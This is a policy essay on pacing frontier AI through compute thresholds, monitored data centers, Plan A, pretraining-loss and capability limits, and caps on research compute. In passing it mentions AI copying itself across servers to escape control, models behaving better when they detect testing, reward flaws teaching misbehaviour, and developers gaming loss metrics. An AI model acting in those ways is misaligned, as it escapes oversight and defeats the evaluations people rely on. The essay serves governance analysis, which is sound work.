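Governments could decide in advance to stop enforcing the threshold once it falls to a certain level. This would apply the Cold War principle that export ceilings should stay above the limit of controllability. If inspectors could reliably find clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents but not smaller ones, the threshold could expire when it reaches about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the most computation such a cluster can do in 90 days. On the illustrative schedule, the threshold would reach that level in February 2030 at g = 3 or November 2028 at g = 6.

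Universities and firms below that level would know the limit would never reach them, and governments would avoid making threats they did not intend to carry out. But from then on, safety would depend on defenses such as secure software, vaccines and rapid detection of new diseases. Governments would have some warning of what to prepare for, because the leading companies usually get a new capability before smaller developers do.

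How well this works depends on the danger. Kokotajlo tells 80,000 Hours that most misuse by terrorists and other weak actors is manageable, but that biological weapons may be easier to make than to defend against. Defenses look weakest against an AI that copies itself from server to server without human help. Barnett cites a RAND study of extreme responses, including shutting down the global internet and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics, and notes that even these might not be enough. Expiry therefore seems more reasonable if the main worry is hacking rather than loss of control over AI.

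A government could also leave small developers alone and slow down the largest ones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest requiring AI companies to devote most of their computing to particular uses. For example, a company might have to use 70 percent to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research whose code and results it publishes, leaving 5 percent for everything else, including training better models.

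Lifland and colleagues propose this for American companies, but they expect it to slow Chinese companies too, which would have less capable models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. Universities and small firms would also have less to copy, so the compute they need for a dangerous model might fall more slowly. This would delay the problem of small clusters but not solve it.

### Moving chips into large sites

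Governments would have far fewer sites to inspect if they moved chips from thousands of small clusters into large data centers. Barnett recommends selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing over the internet, so that they keep their access.

Under the draft treaty, existing data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where they are, but owners of clusters below 1,000 would have to move their chips to monitored sites. They would still own the chips and could use them remotely for permitted work. Governments could buy chips from owners who preferred to sell, or offer cheap electricity to those who moved their chips. Remote access is good enough for demanding work, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing.

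This arrangement would also make a falling threshold much easier to enforce, because inspectors who already monitored every chip would not have to search more buildings each time it fell. They would still have to check smaller and smaller jobs, so the cost would rise.

The main disadvantage is that users depend on whoever runs the sites. A hospital may not want to send patient records to another country, and a small state may fear that its host will cut off access during a dispute. Regional data centers could reduce these concerns. In 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo suggests that the United States build some of its new data centers in a country such as Mongolia, and China some of its own in a country such as Canada. If the agreement collapsed, each rival could then seize or disable the other's chips with less risk of war. The host countries could demand a share of the computing, or the right to see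 how the companies use it.

Some institutions might be able to keep their chips if they accepted a technical restriction. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another but an outside connection too slow for training across sites. They think this design would require only minor changes to existing technology, and the chips could still run models that answer users' questions. The permitted groups would have to shrink as the threshold fell, because at the speed assumed in the table, 128 H100s need about 228 days to perform 10^24 FLOP but only 23 days to perform 10^23.

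Concentrating chips works best before they spread. Few factories make the chips, so governments can direct new ones to large sites relatively easily. Taking back chips that universities and firms have used for years would require much more money and political support.

### Plan A: keeping the monitored projects ahead

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a recommendation rather than a forecast. Under the plan, the United States and China would find most of the world's chips, put them in data centers that both could inspect, and allow AI there to improve at an agreed pace. Plan A proposes this instead of lowering a compute threshold until it covers every small cluster. The AI in these data centers should then stay more capable than anything a smaller, hidden project could build.

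In the scenario, the two countries have their monitoring in place by 2030 and raise the permitted level of capability together. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and use that AI to work on making more powerful AI safe. They delay superintelligence until 2040.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. A secret project with the other 1.5 percent would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. *Additional research for Plan A* estimates in more detail how much computing China could divert before the agreement without giving the United States clear evidence, with an 80 percent interval of 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's total. A commenter puts the median at 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

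Although that is a small share, 1.5 million H100-equivalents could perform 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days at the speed assumed in the table, which is 46 times the illustrative schedule's starting limit. Anyone who thought a model trained with 10^26 FLOP was too dangerous to exist would consider this a failure. Plan A tolerates it because the monitored projects would have around a hundred times as much computing. A lead that large may keep one country from dominating another, but it might not prevent damage from a hidden AI that could design a pandemic or escape human control.

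In 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo argues that anyone who fears hidden clusters should be even more worried about the present, because if a small secret project could build superintelligence in two years, the leading companies could probably do it in a few months. This is a good argument for slowing the leaders down first, but it does not make the hidden project safe. Kokotajlo accepts that such a project could become dangerous over decades.

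Better algorithms would shorten that time. Astral Codex Ten warns that once academic hardware can train a dangerous AI, rivals who do not trust each other can no longer make a reliable agreement. On the illustrative schedule, large university clusters reach that point in February 2031 at g = 3, barely a year after Plan A takes effect. They would not reach it until 2040 if training efficiency improved by only about 40 percent a year.

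Plan A tries to slow this progress by having the monitored projects rely mainly on more computing power, because algorithms can spread to hidden projects but chips in inspected data centers cannot. It would also make companies publish their AI research, which should help outsiders notice dangerous work but could help a secret project too. *AI 2040* gives the example of a company that discovers how to make AI learn continuously, news that is "a huge gift" to any covert projects.

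In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that researchers might discover and publish a method that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* similarly argues that few sudden breakthroughs have worked with far less computing than the leading models use. Both replies fit the evidence that small models gain less from better algorithms, but a single exception could defeat the plan.

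Some people who like the overall approach would restrict computing more and algorithms less. Plan A allows the world's stock of chips to keep growing, and Tom Davidson calls the extra chips "dry tinder" because they would make a renewed race much faster if the agreement collapsed. *Additional research for Plan A* suggests a version that mainly limits computing, which might also be easier to enforce. A contributor to the original project thinks tight limits on chip supply could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Fewer chips would reach universities and firms under this version, but each would become more useful as algorithms improved.

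### Whether unmonitored clusters are already large enough

On December 5, 2026, responding to Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute, backslashN suggested that unmonitored computing might become dangerous very soon, or might be already. If models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP are dangerous, the illustrative schedule starts too high, and many clusters it would not cover for years are already a problem.

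Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. If matching Claude Fable 5.0 still takes about 10^26 FLOP, as he guesses, a university with 500 H100s would need about 16 years to do so at the speed assumed in the table, and longer to match Fable 5.2.

A large secret project could be much faster. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips have no known owner. A cluster of 32,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and the missing chips would be enough for about 30 such clusters if they were all as fast as H100s, although they are probably scattered among many owners. Barnett did not consider the models of mid-2026 catastrophically dangerous. If the latest models aren't either, governments have some time left to find the missing chips.

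## November and December 2026: limits on measured capability instead of computing

A compute threshold limits the computing used to train a model, so it has to keep falling as better algorithms get more capability from the same computing. In late 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic debated limiting something closer to capability instead. Such a limit might not need to change as training became more efficient, and nobody would have to estimate g.

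### What pretraining loss measures

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p_i.

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text, and p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss, L, and a lower perplexity, e^L, mean better predictions. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens.

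In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed this measure as a basis for shared safety standards. He regards a language model as a compressor, because a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space, and he thinks better compression is the main source of surprising new abilities.

OpenAI tested 13 of its models on the same private sample of its own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz,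 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the loss curve is an artifact of the measurement. OpenAI admits that its sample is small.

A common approximation shows why a loss limit already allows for better algorithms:

L = E + A/(aC)^α.

C is the training compute and a is the efficiency of the algorithms, so aC is effective compute. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, and A and α are constants. A fixed limit on L therefore corresponds to a fixed amount of effective compute. If a grows by a factor of g each year, the training compute that reaches the limit after t years is C0/g^t. A declining compute threshold follows the same formula, but a limit on L doesn't require anyone to forecast g or vote on a cut. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes prefers perplexity to compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

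### Tying each limit to safeguards

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a loss that none of them will go below until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. After reaching that milestone, developers would agree on the next limit and its requirements.

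He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI's best unreleased model had reached 0.732 by November. Getting from there to 0.70 would take about two and a half months at the pace of 2026, and almost a year and a half at the earlier pace. A loss limit therefore reduces the uncertainty about g, but not about where the danger begins. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

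On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in AI capability. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026).

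These limits would loosen over time, whereas a compute threshold tied to a fixed danger has to tighten. Heim and Koessler's argument implies that a compute threshold should change by a factor of d/g a year, where d is the growth in the capability society can safely tolerate. A loss limit accounts for the part of g that comes from pretraining. People would still have to judge d, and Altman and Brockman would require developers to prove that their safeguards work before claiming that d had grown.

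### Kaplan's case against a loss limit

Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's figures. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of his article, lists a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.279 for three Sonnet models in 2024 and 2025, and 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2. An unreleased model from November 2026 reached 0.225.

Anthropic's figures look much lower than OpenAI's partly because the companies use different test texts and units. They also divide text into tokens differently, as Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). If one company's software splits the same text into 30 percent more tokens, an equally good model will have a 23 percent lower loss per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, but the companies would still need a common test text.

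Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool and a better guide to capability than training compute. He even thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without a single run above 10^26 FLOP. But he objects to using loss as the limit, mainly because it misses what a model learns later through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for good answers. He compared four OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score:

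| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. Loss gives a minimum for how capable a model can become but no maximum, as Kaplan says in Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026).

A loss limit might therefore have to rise over time. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 are worth about 0.06 in loss, or almost three years of OpenAI's progress before 2026. The lowest permitted loss would have had to rise by that much to hold capability steady. This calculation is rough and uses only a few models, but Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* finds a similar pattern in models that anyone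 can download. Among those with the same loss, capability rose about half as fast as it did among the best open models overall, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. If that holds for the leading companies, a loss limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

Developers could also easily make their loss look worse. They might change how training winds down, add other training goals, or let the format of the test text drift from what the model is used to. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Suppose one token in 200 contains a Z, and the model gives each of them a probability of one in 500 million. These tokens alone would add 0.1 to its loss, more than three times the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's better unreleased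 model. Customers would not object, because they don't pay for low loss. To get a low score on a capability index, by contrast, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

Finally, Kaplan fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a flaw in how one of them assigns rewards can teach a model to misbehave. In Anthropic's automated tests, larger models from the same generation misbehaved less. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, and Fable 5.2, the largest, scored 2.67 (lower is better). However, Fable 5.2 was the most likely to detect that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it was being tested.

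OpenAI worries more about the opposite risk, because models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the AI systems that monitor them to improve too. Evidence from four models made by one company is not enough to determine which risk is greater.

Pachocki can reasonably answer that he proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements," and that he acknowledged that loss doesn't reflect later training and is hard to compare between companies. A developer can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins and before anyone has thought of a test for a new ability. Larsen and colleagues think a temporary freeze on loss would help somewhat, though less than other ways of slowing AI down.

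### Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and figures on how much AI is speeding up AI research and how closely people oversee that work. Independent evaluators inside the companies would check the results. He also supports a waiting period, an idea from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A company would not use a new frontier model for AI research until a set number of days after training.

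A limit on an index score would not need a declining schedule, since the same score should mean the same capability however little computing the model took. But developers learn the score only after training, and the tests have to be updated as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Kaplan's best reply is that the waiting period gives evaluators time to examine a model before it can help build its successor. The model could still be stolen during that period.

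### Capping the computing used for research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal from the AI Futures Project, suggests that a company could use no more than 15 percent of its computing to make AI more capable. In its example of a company today, such research takes 64 percent and serving customers takes 19 percent.

The company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, how long it took, and which model and data it used. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, then decide which jobs count toward the cap. Work that makes AI both safer and more capable would count, as would training on conversations with customers. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as outside the cap. An independent auditor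 would check them.

Companies might cheat by renting computing elsewhere or by labeling capability research as something else. On the plan's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) estimate that strict auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to evade the rules. If that means 6 percent of a company's total computing, a company that reported using 15 percent for capability research might be using 21 percent. The idea already has some support in the industry, since Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its computing.

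Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They don't expect this to be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable, such as Plan A or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty.

A fixed cap is adequate for that purpose, but it would weaken over a longer period because it limits only the share of computing used for research. Cutting the share from 64 to 15 percent reduces research computing by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total computing doubled every year, research computing would return to its old level in 2.1 years with the cap still in force. Better research methods would shorten that time. If each chip-hour also produced 1.5 times as much progress as the year before, the cap would have to fall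 threefold a year, from 15 percent to 5 and then 1.7, to keep research at the same pace. Research would still continue, so models would eventually reach any given level of danger.

However, the cap could make a compute threshold easier to maintain by slowing the research that makes training more efficient. If it halved the pace of that research, a g of 9 would fall to 3, and a hundredfold fall in the threshold would take 4.2 years instead of 2.1. Secret projects elsewhere would slow only to the extent that they depended on the capped companies' methods and models.

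### What a rival could see

All these plans depend on developers cooperating. A state that threatens to sabotage a rival's project needs a limit it can check for itself before the model is finished.

| Measure | Visible from outside? | Known before training ends? | Usable against a state that signed nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Partly, from chips, buildings and power use | Yes, as an estimate | Yes, if the site is large enough to find |
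| Pretraining loss | No, unless the model is released | Yes, but only to the developer | Only with spies or stolen files |
| Capability index | Only for released models | No | Only after release or theft |
| Share of computing used for research | No | Yes, through regular disclosures | Only with spies |

Pretraining loss is a particularly poor trigger. To check it, a rival would have to run the unfinished model on a text that both sides accepted as a fair test. If they agreed on the text in advance, the developer could train on it. If one side kept the text secret, the other would have no reason to trust the result. Inspectors could write a new text for each test, but they would still need access to the model.

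A capability index is easier for outsiders to use, since they can test any public model. But public models may be well behind the developers' internal ones. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 in November 2026, while Fable 5.2, its best released model, scored 179.4. Small differences are also hard to measure. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an uncertainty range from 151.5 to 158.4. If two states had agreed on a limit of 155, they could cite this result for opposite conclusions about whether the model exceeded it.

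Even invited inspectors may not be able to tell a rival what they saw. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's assessment to protect information that could speed up other developers. An American company would presumably be even more careful with a report intended for Beijing.

The size of a training run is a worse measure of danger than any of these alternatives, except perhaps the research share, but a rival can at least estimate the computing available for it. Pachocki, Kaplan, Larsen and Dean could fairly answer that they were designing rules for companies, and that a test score should never be grounds for bombing a data center.

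### Developers outside the agreement

American companies might slow down voluntarily while Chinese ones do not. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A one-year delay could therefore eliminate that lead.

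In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI computing as China. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. But capping the share of computing it spends on research at 15 percent would remove most of that advantage. If the Chinese company kept spending 64 percent of its computing on research, the American one would have only about four-fifths as much research computing. It might stay ahead by using better AI, but not by much. The Chinese company might also slow down, as Lifland and colleagues expect.

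China would have to take part in any longer delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

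### Using capability data to lower a compute threshold

States could also combine the two approaches. Inspectors would still enforce a limit on training compute, and data on loss and capability would determine how far that limit fell each year. This combination is an inference from the proposals above, none of which appears to include it.

Developers in the participating countries would confidentially report the compute, loss and test scores of each large training run. Every year, a technical body would find the smallest run that had reached a chosen score. If the smallest took 8 × 10^25 FLOP one year and 10^25 the next, the body would lower the threshold by a factor of eight. It would measure g directly, with far better data than those behind the outside estimates, which range from 1 to 50.

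The body would need test scores as well as loss. If half of all efficiency gains came after pretraining, as Ivanov's result loosely suggests, measuring only loss would give a g of 4 when the true value was 16. The body would also need data on unreleased models. By August 2026 Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, almost as low as Fable 5.2's.

A company that wanted a high threshold could keep its most efficient run out of the data, and its government might encourage this. The treaty could discourage it by making a large cut the default, such as a sixfold cut every year unless the developers' records and the evaluators inside their companies showed that a smaller one was enough. Companies would then have a reason to share their data, although those with the most efficient methods would still have a reason to hide them. A state outside the treaty would supply no data, so the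 threshold would need a margin for methods that only that state knew.
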